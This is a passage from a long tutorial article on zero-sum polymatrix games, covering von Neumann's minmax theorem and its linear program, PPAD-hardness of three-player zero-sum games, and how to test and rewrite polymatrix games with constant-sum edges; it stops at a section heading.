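# Zero-sum polymatrix games: how to define, recognise, solve and apply them

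## Two-player zero-sum games and why a third player breaks them

In a zero-sum polymatrix game, many players each play a separate two-player game with every neighbour in a network, and everyone's payoffs always add up to zero. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, a two-player game has a definite value, and each player has a strategy that secures it. Computers can now find these strategies quickly, even in large games. Nearly all of these properties can be lost when a third player is added, but a good part of them survives in zero-sum polymatrix games, which are a broad class of many-player games.

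### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player in every combination of actions. Matching pennies is the usual small example. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. If the coins match, the first player wins a penny from the second; if they differ, the second wins a penny from the first. In a table, the first player (she) chooses the row and the second (he) chooses the column:

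| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |

Each matrix entry is the row player's payoff, and the column player receives its negative, so one matrix describes the whole game. A general two-player game needs two matrices, one for each player.

No pair of fixed actions is stable here. If both players show heads, the column player would rather have shown tails. Once he switches, the row player wants to switch too, and the cycle continues. Players can avoid this cycle by randomising. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and the expected payoff is the average payoff over the resulting outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The opponent may know the probabilities but not the action drawn. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) states this convention explicitly.

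Suppose the column player shows heads with probability q. Heads then earns the row player q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and tails earns her 1 − 2q. Her best response, the strategy that earns the most against her opponent's, is heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if q is below it. At exactly 1/2 both actions earn 0, so any mixture is a best response. The same calculation applies to the column player with the signs reversed. So if both players show heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. A strategy profile (one strategy for each player) with that property is a Nash equilibrium, and this is the only one in matching pennies.

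Around 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) points out that his proof gives no method for finding one. For two-player zero-sum games, a fast method exists.

### The minmax theorem and its linear program

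Take a zero-sum game with payoff matrix A, whose entry aᵢⱼ goes to the row player when she picks row i and he picks column j. Let x be her mixed strategy and y his. Her expected payoff is the sum of xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ over all rows and columns. If she is a pessimist, she assumes that he will find the worst reply to whatever x she chooses, and she picks the x whose worst case is best. If he is a pessimist too, he picks the y that leaves her the least even when she replies as well as she can. Her guarantee obviously cannot exceed the ceiling that he can impose. Von Neumann's minmax theorem closes the gap between them:

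max over x of (min over y of Σ xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ) = min over y of (max over x of Σ xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ) = v

The number v is the value of the game.

Finding the two strategies is a linear program, that is, a problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear equations and inequalities. One observation makes it so. Against a fixed x, his mixture of columns costs him an average of what the single columns cost, and an average is never below its smallest term. She therefore only has to guard against single columns:

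```
maximise    v
subject to  x₁a₁ⱼ + x₂a₂ⱼ + … + xₘaₘⱼ ≥ v    for every column j
            x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ = 1,   every xᵢ ≥ 0
```

His problem is the mirror image:

```
minimise    w
subject to  aᵢ₁y₁ + aᵢ₂y₂ + … + aᵢₙyₙ ≤ w    for every row i
            y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ = 1,   every yⱼ ≥ 0
```

These two programs are duals of each other, which means that the value of any feasible solution to one bounds the value of every feasible solution to the other. Both always have feasible solutions, so the duality theorem of linear programming makes their best values equal. This equality, v = w, is the minmax theorem. According to von Stengel, George Dantzig described his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947 and got back an "eye-popping" lecture on duality. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, notes that algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial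 time. Their running time grows only as a power of the input size, whereas an exponential algorithm soon needs longer than the lifetime of the universe as the input grows.

A small matrix shows the method at work.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Players who refuse to randomise do badly here. Top can lose her 1 and Bottom can lose her 2, so the best she can guarantee with a fixed action is −1. For him, A can cost 2, B can cost 3 and C always costs 1, so C looks like the safe choice. Between −1 and 1 there is a gap, and the linear program closes it. Write x for the probability that she plays Top. The three column constraints become

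4x − 2 ≥ v,  3 − 4x ≥ v,  1 ≥ v.

As x increases, the left side of the A constraint rises and that of the B constraint falls. They meet at x = 5/8, where both equal 1/2 and the C constraint is slack, so v = 1/2. His optimal strategy is to play A and B with probability 1/2 each and never play C, although it looks safe. He then loses 1/2 on average against either Top or Bottom. A reader can check this without trusting the solver, because her strategy guarantees her at least 1/2 and his limits her to at most 1/2, so neither can improve.

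In a constant-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, and a zero-sum game is the case where that number is 0. Adding a constant to every entry of the payoff matrix adds the same constant to every expected payoff, so it changes the value of the game but not the best responses.

### What the solution is good for

In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal solutions to the two linear programs. To see that every equilibrium is such a pair, let u be the row player's payoff in an equilibrium (x, y). Since y is a best response to x, u is the least she can get when she plays x, so u is at most v. Since x is a best response to y, u is the most she can get against y, so u is at least v. Hence u = v, which means x guarantees her v and y holds her to at most v.

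Three useful facts follow. First, each player has one value, which is their payoff in every equilibrium. In the game above, her value is 1/2 and his is −1/2.

Each equilibrium strategy also guarantees its player's value against any opponent, so she need not predict him or even believe that he understands the game. But another strategy may earn her more against a particular opponent. If he always plays B, Bottom would earn her 3, while her 5/8 mixture still earns only 1/2.

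Equilibrium strategies are also exchangeable. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, then so are (x, y′) and (x′, y), because each of the four strategies is optimal regardless of which equilibrium it came from. For instance, if both entries in column C are lowered from 1 to 1/2, he has a second optimal strategy, which is to always play C. She still plays Top with probability 5/8, and her expected payoff is the same whichever of the two he uses. Any mixture of his two strategies is also optimal, because the optimal solutions of a linear program form a convex set.

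### Paying a third player to balance the books

With three players, zero-sum means that the three payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. This constrains the players' interests much less than it does in a two-player game, where whatever hurts one player helps the other. Among three players, two can gain together at the expense of the third.

It takes one step to show how little the condition rules out. Start from any two-player game at all, with no restriction on its payoffs. Add a third player who has a single action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The total is now zero in every outcome. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern knew of this construction in 1944. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, call the newcomer a "dummy"; the name here will be a passive player. They illustrate the trouble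 with Battle of the Sexes, in which a wife and a husband both want to spend the evening together but she prefers the opera and he prefers football. With the passive player's payoff in third place, the game is:

| Wife \ Husband | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 3, 2, −5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 3, −5 |

The passive player has nothing to decide, and the other two get the same payoffs as before. So the three-player game has the same three equilibria as the two-player game: both go to the opera, both go to football, or each picks their own favourite with probability 3/5.

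None of the two-player facts still holds. The wife gets 3, 2 or 6/5 depending on the equilibrium, so she has no single value (the passive player gets −5, −5 or −12/5). Her equilibrium strategies guarantee her little. If she plays her part of the opera equilibrium and he plays his part of the football equilibrium, both get 0, so equilibrium strategies are not exchangeable either. Her mixed equilibrium strategy, which chooses opera with probability 3/5, earns only 4/5 if he always chooses football, whereas choosing opera with probability 2/5 would guarantee her the full 6/5. Averaging two equilibria also need not give an equilibrium. Halfway between the two pure equilibria, each spouse tosses a fair coin, and she would then do better to go to the opera for certain, earning 3/2 on average against 1 for football.

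The problem seems to remain even when the third player is not passive, as in three-player Kuhn poker, a zero-sum toy version of poker with four cards and one round of betting. The game has an infinite family of known equilibria, so a player who wants to play an equilibrium must first choose one, with no assurance that the others have chosen to match. Ganzfried and colleagues picked an equilibrium that earlier work had singled out as robust and ran it against ten programs from a class project, in matches of 3,000 hands. It came first, with a total of 2.81 against 2.54 for the runner-up (in units of 100,000 chips). This is encouraging for equilibrium play in practice, but the experiment tested only ten particular opponents, whereas the two-player theorem holds against any opponent.

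### What PPAD-complete means

The passive player also spoils the computation. The reason lies in how hard general two-player games are.

Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, illustrates the idea of a guaranteed solution with a maze that has one entrance. The path from the entrance must eventually split or reach a dead end, so the maze must contain at least one such place. The formal version, End of the Line, uses a network of arrows in which every point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. It also gives a starting point with an arrow out and none in. The line from that point must stop somewhere, so another endpoint exists, and the task is to find one. A short program computes the neighbours of any point, but there are 2ⁿ points, one for each string of n bits, so following the line could take time exponential in n.

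PPAD (short for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph") is the class of search problems that can be translated efficiently into End of the Line. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if End of the Line also translates efficiently into it. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all the others. Finding a Nash equilibrium is a natural candidate, since Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but doesn't show how to find one. Because an equilibrium always exists, finding one can't be NP-complete unless other widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the problem as "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be" given that guarantee.

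Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and two teams then independently extended the result to three players, as *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts. Equilibria of games with three or more players can involve irrational probabilities, so these results concern equilibria up to a tiny error. Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete, although many people had expected it to be easier.

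Adding the passive player to any two-player game produces a three-player zero-sum game that is only slightly longer to write down. Deleting the passive player from an equilibrium of the new game leaves an equilibrium of the original. A fast algorithm for three-player zero-sum games would therefore solve all two-player games quickly, and Cai and Daskalakis, in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, conclude that finding an equilibrium is already PPAD-complete for three-player zero-sum games. Questions about particular equilibria are harder. Solving one linear program shows whether a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which every player's payoff is 0. For three players, *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) shows that the same question is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities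 has a solution in real numbers.

No one has proved that PPAD-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, all of PPAD would be easy. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". The belief that PPAD-complete problems are hard rests on decades of failed attempts to solve them quickly and, more recently, on cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem by Bitansky and colleagues that bases the hardness of PPAD on two problems that cryptographers already assume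 to be hard. This belief concerns the worst case. Li and colleagues report that two-player games with random payoffs can, with high probability, be solved in polynomial time.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a stated small amount by switching, does not make the general case easy either. With payoffs between 0 and 1, every strategy profile is an approximate equilibrium if the stated amount is 1, so the weakest meaningful goal is some fixed amount below 1 that works for any number of players. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves this goal, provided that End of the Line takes nearly exponential time. That assumption is related to the exponential time hypothesis, which two 2026 preprints, one from OpenAI and one from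 Anthropic's Claude, report refuting with faster algorithms. The savings in those algorithms are too small to contradict the End of the Line assumption directly. The hardness carries over to zero-sum games with one more player, because the added player is passive and cannot deviate.

So the zero-sum condition alone doesn't make a game easier to solve once there are three players. But the construction relies on the passive player's payoff depending on the combination of the other two players' actions, which in general can't be written as a sum of separate payoffs from its interactions with each of them. Cai and Daskalakis regard games with such three-way interactions as beyond the reach of efficient methods. The remaining question is which many-player zero-sum games without them are still easy to solve.

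## Writing a game as a graph of two-player games

In a polymatrix game, every payoff comes from a pair of players, so there are no three-way interactions. A graph shows which pairs play each other.

### The definition

Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games*, define a polymatrix game by

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of edges, each an unordered pair of players, which join the players into the interaction graph;
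- a finite set of actions for every player;
- a two-player game for every edge, the edge game, between the players at its two ends.

An edge game can have any payoffs at all, so it takes two matrices. For the edge between i and j, the matrix Aⁱʲ holds i's payoffs, with i's actions as rows and j's as columns, and Aʲⁱ holds j's payoffs, with j's actions as rows. Every player chooses one action and plays it on all of her edges. If s is the outcome in which the players choose s₁, …, sₙ, player i receives

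pᵢ(s) = sum of Aⁱʲ(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all neighbours j of i.

A player must use the same action against all her neighbours, so her best reply to one may do badly against another. If she could choose a separate action for each neighbour, the edge games would be unrelated.

The format allows influence to run in only one direction, in which case one of the edge's two matrices is all zeros. It also allows a penalty that depends only on a player's own action, which can be included in her payoffs on any one of her edges. *Social Network Games* (Simon and Apt, 2012) studies consumers who each adopt one product or none. A consumer who adopts a product earns the total weight of the neighbours who chose it too, minus a threshold that represents her resistance to it. The weights go on the edges, and the threshold can go on any one of her edges.

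A polymatrix game is zero-sum if

p₁(s) + p₂(s) + … + pₙ(s) = 0 for every outcome s.

The players' payoffs must sum to zero in every outcome, but individual edge games can have a nonzero sum as long as the others offset it. Because the total is zero in every outcome, it is also zero on average under any mixed strategies. Checking every outcome is impractical in a large game because the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of players, but a faster test exists.

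### How much smaller the description gets

A full payoff table lists a payoff for every player in every outcome. With n players and m actions each, that makes n·mⁿ numbers. The edge matrices hold at most n(n − 1)m² numbers, and they reach this maximum only when every pair of players has an edge. With three actions per player:

| Players | Full payoff table | Edge matrices, all pairs joined |
|---|---|---|
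| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 1,215 | 180 |
| 10 | 590,490 | 810 |
| 20 | 69,735,688,020 | 3,420 |

At eight bytes a number, the table for 20 players would take up about 558 gigabytes. If the 20 players stand in a line and each plays only their neighbours, 342 numbers describe the game.

A game with a short description can still be hard to solve. A single edge with arbitrary payoffs is a general two-player game, and finding an equilibrium of one is already PPAD-complete. *An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Igwe and colleagues, 2016) found that an exact method solves fairly large polymatrix games in reasonable time without any zero-sum condition. That result covers only the games tested, and a guarantee for every game has to come from the payoffs adding up to zero.

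### From one edge to a triangle

A zero-sum polymatrix game with two players and one edge is an ordinary zero-sum matrix game, so the class includes every game that von Neumann's minimax theorem covers. If no two edges share a player, each edge is a separate game.

The simplest new shape is the star, in which one central player plays everyone else and the others play only her. If every edge is zero-sum, each outer player's only aim is to beat the central player, so she can safely assume the worst on every edge. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem*, write this as a linear program in which she picks one mixed strategy to maximise the sum of her guarantees against the separate opponents. She may have to give up one guarantee to improve another. Suppose she plays matching pennies for a stake of 1 with one neighbour, while a second neighbour,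 who has only one action, pays her 3 whenever she shows heads. If she tosses a fair coin, she breaks even against the first and collects 3/2 on average from the second. If she always shows heads, she loses 1 to the first but collects 3 from the second, for a better total of 2.

A path of three players is also a star, with the middle player at the centre. The two end players don't play each other, but the middle player's choice of action can affect both their payoffs. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which she can switch to an action that lowers one neighbour's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 1. Her own total payoff stays the same, and both edges remain zero-sum.

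The argument for the star fails with four players in a line, because every player has a neighbour who also plays someone else. If player 2 prepares for the worst that player 3 could do to her, she may be preparing for something that will never happen, because player 3 also has to think about player 4.

One example is the triangle with players u, v and w that Daskalakis and Papadimitriou describe. In a numerical version, each player shows heads or tails.

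- On the edge between u and v, u wins 2 from v if their coins match and loses 2 otherwise.
- On the edge between u and w, u wins 1 from w if their coins match and loses 1 otherwise.
- On the edge between v and w, w pays v 10 whenever v shows heads, whatever w does.

Player v shows heads, since tails could gain her at most 4 from u and would lose her 10 against w. Player u can predict this and also shows heads, while w shows tails. The payoffs are 1 for u, 8 for v and −9 for w. Under the star program, u would have tossed a fair coin and expected 0. She earns more here, although she plays only matching pennies, because v has more at stake against w.

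### Stacking the edge games into one matrix

All the edge matrices of a game fit into one square matrix R, which has a row and a column for every combination of a player and an action. The entry in row (i, s) and column (j, r) is what player i earns on the edge with j when i plays s and j plays r. It is 0 if i and j have no edge, and also if i and j are the same player. For the triangle:

| | u: H | u: T | v: H | v: T | w: H | w: T |
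|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u: H** | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| **u: T** | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| **v: H** | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **v: T** | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **w: H** | −1 | 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **w: T** | 1 | −1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stacking the players' mixed strategies in one column gives a vector x, which is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) for the equilibrium above. The product Rx = (1, −1, 8, 2, −11, −9) lists each action's payoff against the other players' strategies. Player u gets 1 from heads and would get −1 from tails, v gets 8 from heads and would get 2 from tails, and w gets −9 from tails and would get −11 from heads, so nobody gains by switching.

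Multiplying Rx by xᵀ from the left weights each action's earnings by its probability and adds the results. The sum, xᵀRx, is the total payoff of all players, here 1 + 8 − 9 = 0. A polymatrix game is zero-sum exactly when xᵀRx = 0 for every x that consists of one probability distribution per player.

In the triangle, every edge is zero-sum, so each entry of R is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, and the terms of xᵀRx cancel in pairs. If a game is zero-sum overall but not on every edge, R lacks this symmetry, yet xᵀRx is still 0 for every strategy profile.

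Because the game is built from two-player games, each entry of Rx is a weighted sum of the other players' probabilities. In a general three-player game, a player's expected payoff from an action contains products of her two opponents' probabilities, which a linear program cannot handle.

Several papers use the same device under other names. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024) calls it a "consolidated payoff matrix". *Bilinear Games* (2011) turns any polymatrix game into a symmetric two-player game in which each player chooses a whole column x. An equilibrium of this game corresponds to an equilibrium of the original game exactly when both players choose the same column.

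### Does a payoff table split into pairs?

Often a game arrives as rules or as a table of payoffs, with no edge games in sight. To find out whether it is a polymatrix game, take one player's payoff u and hold her own action fixed. Pick any two other players, let the first switch between actions a and a′ and the second between b and b′, and keep everyone else still. The payoff splits into pairwise parts if and only if

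u(a, b) − u(a′, b) = u(a, b′) − u(a′, b′)

for all such choices. In words, the effect of one opponent's switch must not depend on what another opponent is doing.

Any sum of pairwise payoffs passes the test, since the second opponent's terms cancel on both sides. Conversely, any payoff u that passes is a sum of pairwise payoffs. Suppose every opponent starts at a chosen reference action and they switch one at a time to the actions they actually play. If the test holds, each switch changes u by an amount that depends only on the player's own action and that opponent's. So u is the payoff at the reference point plus one term per opponent. The payoff at the reference point depends only on the player's own action, so it can be added to the payoff on any one of the player's edges.

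A game may not split into two-player games even if each player's payoff depends only on her neighbours. *Graphical Games and Decomposition* (Arditti, Como and Fagnani, 2020) gives the example of a player who can buy a good or borrow it from a neighbour who has bought it. If she does not buy, she gets 1 when at least one neighbour has the good and 0 otherwise. The first neighbour's purchase is worth 1 to her and the second is worth nothing, so her payoff is not a sum of separate payoffs from each neighbour. For games that cannot be split into two-player games, *Separable games* (2020) proves that there is always a smallest arrangement of groups of players over which the payoffs split. Some of those groups contain three or more players.

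The three-player Battle of the Sexes also cannot be written as a graph of two-player games. Its passive player pays 5 whenever the spouses end up together, so if the wife switches from football to opera, he loses 5 when the husband is at the opera and gains 5 when the husband is at the football. In a graph of two-player games, the effect of her switch on his payoff would not depend on the husband's choice.

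Some passive players pass the test. Suppose two people can each pay 1 to give the other 3. Each gift raises their joint payoff by 2, whatever the other person does, so a passive player who brings the total to zero loses 2 per gift, and the test holds.

But adding a passive player who passes the test cannot bring a hard problem into the class. If he passes, the payoffs of the two original players add up to f(a) + g(b), where a is the row player's action and b the column player's. Subtracting g(b) from the row player's payoff and f(a) from the column player's makes the two payoffs add up to zero. Neither player can influence the amount subtracted from their own payoff, so their best responses don't change. Arditti and colleagues call games related in this way strategically equivalent. The original game was therefore equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game, and a linear program could have solved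 it without the passive player.

Poker without a house fee is constant-sum, but even three-player Kuhn poker cannot be written as a polymatrix game. Each player puts in 1 chip, receives one of the four cards, and may bet 1 more. Suppose the first player always bets, whatever card she holds. If both opponents always fold, she wins 2. If one always calls and the other always folds, she wins 3 or loses 2 with equal probability, which averages 1/2. If both always call, she wins 4 a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, which averages 0. So an opponent who changes from folding to calling reduces her average payoff by 3/2 if the other folds but only 1/2 if the other calls, whereas in a polymatrix game the two reductions would be equal.

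A game that fails the test can still be usefully approximated by pairwise games. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) studies how far a given game is from a constant-sum polymatrix game. In its experiments, learning programs played against copies of themselves in Leduc poker, a small version of poker. The results suggest that the programs settle in a region of strategies where a constant-sum polymatrix game is a good approximation.

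Some games that fail the test have a set of equilibria that no polymatrix game shares. *The Polymatrix Gap Conjecture* (Naumov and Simonelli, 2021) gives an example with four players, who each choose 0 or 1. Each player who chose 1 pays one unit to each player who chose 0, except that the payments reverse when exactly two players chose 1. The game is zero-sum because the players only pay each other. Its equilibria in fixed actions are the outcome in which nobody chooses 1 and the four outcomes in which exactly three players do. Naumov and Simonelli prove that any polymatrix game with all five of these equilibria must have another, in which everyone chooses 1. So no set of edge games, zero-sum or not, can reproduce the original game's equilibria.

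### Zero-sum on every edge, or only in total

The gift game shows that a game can be zero-sum overall even when its edges are not. The costs and benefits of the gifts can go on the edge between the two givers, and the passive player's losses on his edges with each of them. Every gift then raises the total payoff on the first edge by 2 and lowers the combined payoffs on the other two by 2, so no edge is even constant-sum.

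The same payoffs can also be written so that every edge is zero-sum. A giver transfers 3 to the other person and collects 2 from the passive player, so she still loses 1, the recipient still gains 3, and the passive player still loses 2. One game can therefore have several sets of edge matrices, and checking the edges one by one may not reveal that the players' total payoff never changes.

Unbalanced edges can arise naturally. Cai and Daskalakis imagine miners who send their gold across the mountains in wagons. Each path belongs to one gang of thieves, which can control several paths but waits on only some of them. The payoffs of all miners and thieves always add up to the amount of gold shipped, so the game is constant-sum, and subtracting that amount from any one player's payoff makes it zero-sum. But the sum of what one miner and one gang earn from each other depends on how much of her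 gold goes through that gang's territory.

If every edge of a polymatrix game is constant-sum, the total payoff is also constant, even if the constants differ from edge to edge. Conversely, Cai and Daskalakis proved that every zero-sum polymatrix game can be rewritten with constant-sum edges without changing any player's payoff in any outcome. The rewriting of the gift game is a simple example.

### Where the class comes from

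*On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (2013) credits polymatrix games to Janovskaja (1968; also spelled Yanovskaya), in *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games*. Howson (1972), in *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games*, gave a constructive proof that every polymatrix game has an equilibrium. Unlike Nash's proof, it shows how to find one, by following a path of partial solutions. The Soviet researchers Ivanilov and Mukhamediev (1978), in *Finding all equilibrium situations for one class of finite non-coalition games*, studied games whose graph is a star, to apply them to problems of decentralised economic control.

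L. M. Bregman and I. N. Fokin published a paper on zero-sum polymatrix games in Russian in 1987 and another in English in 1998, which called them "separable non-cooperative zero-sum games". They found equilibria by solving linear programs of exponential size. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou learned of the 1998 paper only after proving their own result, which covers games with a zero-sum game on every edge. Their method instead solves a single two-player zero-sum game of modest size, and it was the first to run in polynomial time. In 2011 Cai and Daskalakis extended it to games in which all players' payoffs sum to zero but individual edges need not be zero-sum. In 2016 Cai and colleagues published a much shorter proof, which uses one small linear program to find an equilibrium directly. They also gave examples of properties that hold for two-player zero-sum games but not for this larger class.

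## Checking that the total payoff never changes

The definition of a zero-sum polymatrix game covers every outcome, and a game with 20 players and three actions each has 3²⁰ outcomes, or about 3.5 billion. Checking whether each edge is constant-sum is quick, but it would reject some games whose total payoff is constant. In the security game of evaders and inspectors that Cai and colleagues describe, for example, the total payoff is constant although individual edges are not constant-sum.

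Checking that the total payoff never changes is much easier than finding the outcome with the largest total, because it is enough to consider one player changing strategy at a time. Finding the largest total is NP-hard even in a simple game where every player chooses between two sides, and two neighbours get 1 each if they choose different sides and nothing otherwise. In that game, it means dividing the players into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is the max-cut problem.

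### One switch at a time

Write W for the total payoff of all players. Changing one player's action at a time can turn any outcome into any other, so W is constant if and only if no single switch ever changes it. For every player i and every two actions r and s, Cai and colleagues therefore solve the problem

maximise W(r, x₋ᵢ) − W(s, x₋ᵢ) over the other players' mixed strategies x₋ᵢ,

where W(r, x₋ᵢ) is the expected total when i plays r and the others play x₋ᵢ. They prove that the game is constant-sum exactly when the maximum is 0 for every i, r and s. A maximum of 0 means that switching from s to r never raises the total. Exchanging r and s shows that the switch never lowers it either.

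Each of these problems is a linear program, because the payoffs on edges that don't touch i cancel between the two terms, leaving a sum over i's neighbours that is linear in their probabilities. With 20 players and three actions per player, there are 120 programs, each with at most 57 variables. If all the maxima are 0, W is constant, and computing it in any one outcome shows whether that constant is zero.

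These programs are so simple that they don't need a solver. Define the edge sum as what the two players on an edge earn from it together:

Dⁱʲ(r, t) = Aⁱʲ(r, t) + Aʲⁱ(t, r)

When i switches from s to r, the edge sum with neighbour j changes by Dⁱʲ(r, t) − Dⁱʲ(s, t) if j plays t. Each neighbour's strategy appears only in the term for their own edge, so the largest possible change in the total payoff is the sum of the largest changes on each edge. *Semidefinite network games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) uses the same one-switch criterion for games in which a strategy is a matrix, as in quantum games. Each player in these games has infinitely many pure strategies, but the problem still separates into one term per neighbour.

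### The check by hand

Suppose the game is constant-sum and player i switches from s to r. The largest changes in her edge sums add up to 0. So do the smallest changes, because they are the largest changes of the reverse switch with the sign flipped. Since the two totals are equal, the largest and smallest changes must be equal on each edge. The switch therefore changes the edge sum with j by an amount that doesn't depend on j's strategy.

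This leads to two conditions. Number each player's actions from 1 and use action 1 as the reference. Player i's part of the edge sum with j is

fⁱʲ(r) = Dⁱʲ(r, 1) − Dⁱʲ(1, 1),

which is how much the edge sum changes when i plays r instead of 1. The conditions are:

1. On every edge, the edge sum splits into a part for each endpoint: Dⁱʲ(r, t) = Dⁱʲ(1, 1) + fⁱʲ(r) + fʲⁱ(t).
2. For every player and every action, the player's parts add up to 0 across all of her edges.

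Condition 2 requires a sum of 0 only because the parts are measured from action 1, where they are all 0. If you split the edge sums any other way, a player's parts must add up to the same number for each of her actions.

The two conditions are also sufficient. If the edge sums split, the total payoff in any outcome is the sum of Dⁱʲ(1, 1) over all edges plus every player's parts. Each player's parts cancel, so the total is the same in every outcome. The game is zero-sum if that total is 0.

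Condition 1 amounts to an equation between four cells of the edge-sum table:

D(1, 1) + D(r, t) = D(1, t) + D(r, 1)

Cai and colleagues prove this four-cell identity directly. They fix the actions of everyone except i and j, and compare the total payoff in the four outcomes where i plays 1 or r and j plays 1 or t. All four totals are equal, so the totals for (1, 1) and (r, t) add up to the same number as those for (1, t) and (r, 1). In both pairs of outcomes, i plays 1 once and r once, so the payoffs that i and her other neighbours get from each other contribute the same amount to each side. The same is true of j. Everything cancels except the payoffs on the edge between i and j, which leaves the identity.

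The whole check then takes a few lines:

```
for every edge i–j and all actions r, t:
    Dⁱʲ(r, t) = Aⁱʲ(r, t) + Aʲⁱ(t, r)
    require  Dⁱʲ(1, 1) + Dⁱʲ(r, t) = Dⁱʲ(1, t) + Dⁱʲ(r, 1)
for every player i and every action r:
    require  sum over neighbours j of [Dⁱʲ(r, 1) − Dⁱʲ(1, 1)] = 0

constant-sum  if every requirement holds
zero-sum      if, in addition, the sum of Dⁱʲ(1, 1) over all edges is 0
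```

For 20 players who all play each other with three actions, this means 760 four-cell equations, 40 player sums and one final sum, in place of 3.5 billion outcomes. (The equations with r = 1 or t = 1 hold automatically.)

Condition 2, which Cai and Daskalakis state for mixed strategies, also describes the conflict in these games. If a player's neighbours keep their strategies fixed, the total payoff on her edges, hers and theirs combined, is the same whatever she plays. So if she gains 1 by switching strategies, her neighbours together lose 1 on their edges with her. One neighbour may still gain, as long as the others lose correspondingly more.

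### Rewriting the game with constant-sum edges

A game that passes the check can be rewritten with constant-sum edges and the same payoffs, as the gift game was. For the general case, Cai and colleagues define the new payoffs by

Bⁱʲ(r, t) = Aⁱʲ(1, t) + Aʲⁱ(t, 1) − Aʲⁱ(t, r).

The first two terms are what i and j would earn together if i played her first action. Player i receives that sum minus j's original payoff.

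The formula becomes clearer with the edge sums written in. The first two terms are Dⁱʲ(1, t), and j's original payoff is Dⁱʲ(r, t) − Aⁱʲ(r, t). So

Bⁱʲ(r, t) = Aⁱʲ(r, t) + Dⁱʲ(1, t) − Dⁱʲ(r, t) = Aⁱʲ(r, t) − fⁱʲ(r),

where the last step uses condition 1. All the transformation does is subtract each player's own part of the edge sum from her payoff on that edge.

The new edge sum is Dⁱʲ(r, t) − fⁱʲ(r) − fʲⁱ(t), which equals Dⁱʲ(1, 1) for all r and t, so the edge is constant-sum. Player i's total payoff changes by minus the sum of her parts, which is 0 by condition 2. Cai and colleagues give a longer proof that the total payoff doesn't change, starting from the outcome where everyone plays action 1 and switching the players one at a time.

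The new edges are constant-sum but not necessarily zero-sum, and Cai and Daskalakis stress that the theorem needs to allow this. Suppose two couples play separately, and one couple's payoffs always add up to 1 while the other's always add up to −1. The game as a whole is zero-sum, but each player has only one edge, so neither edge can be made zero-sum on this graph without changing somebody's payoff. If the graph is connected, every edge constant can be brought to 0 by repeatedly adding a fixed amount to a player's payoff on one of her edges and subtracting it on another, which leaves her total unchanged.

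A simpler method, used by Cai and Daskalakis, is to subtract half of each edge's constant from both of its players' payoffs. This keeps the equilibria the same, so they could apply Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's earlier theorem for zero-sum edges.

The transformation also simplifies later proofs. MacQueen and Wright assume constant-sum edges throughout, because any zero-sum polymatrix game can be rewritten to have them. *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-agent Games* (2022) proves one of its lemmas by first rewriting the game in this way.

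### An example with three players

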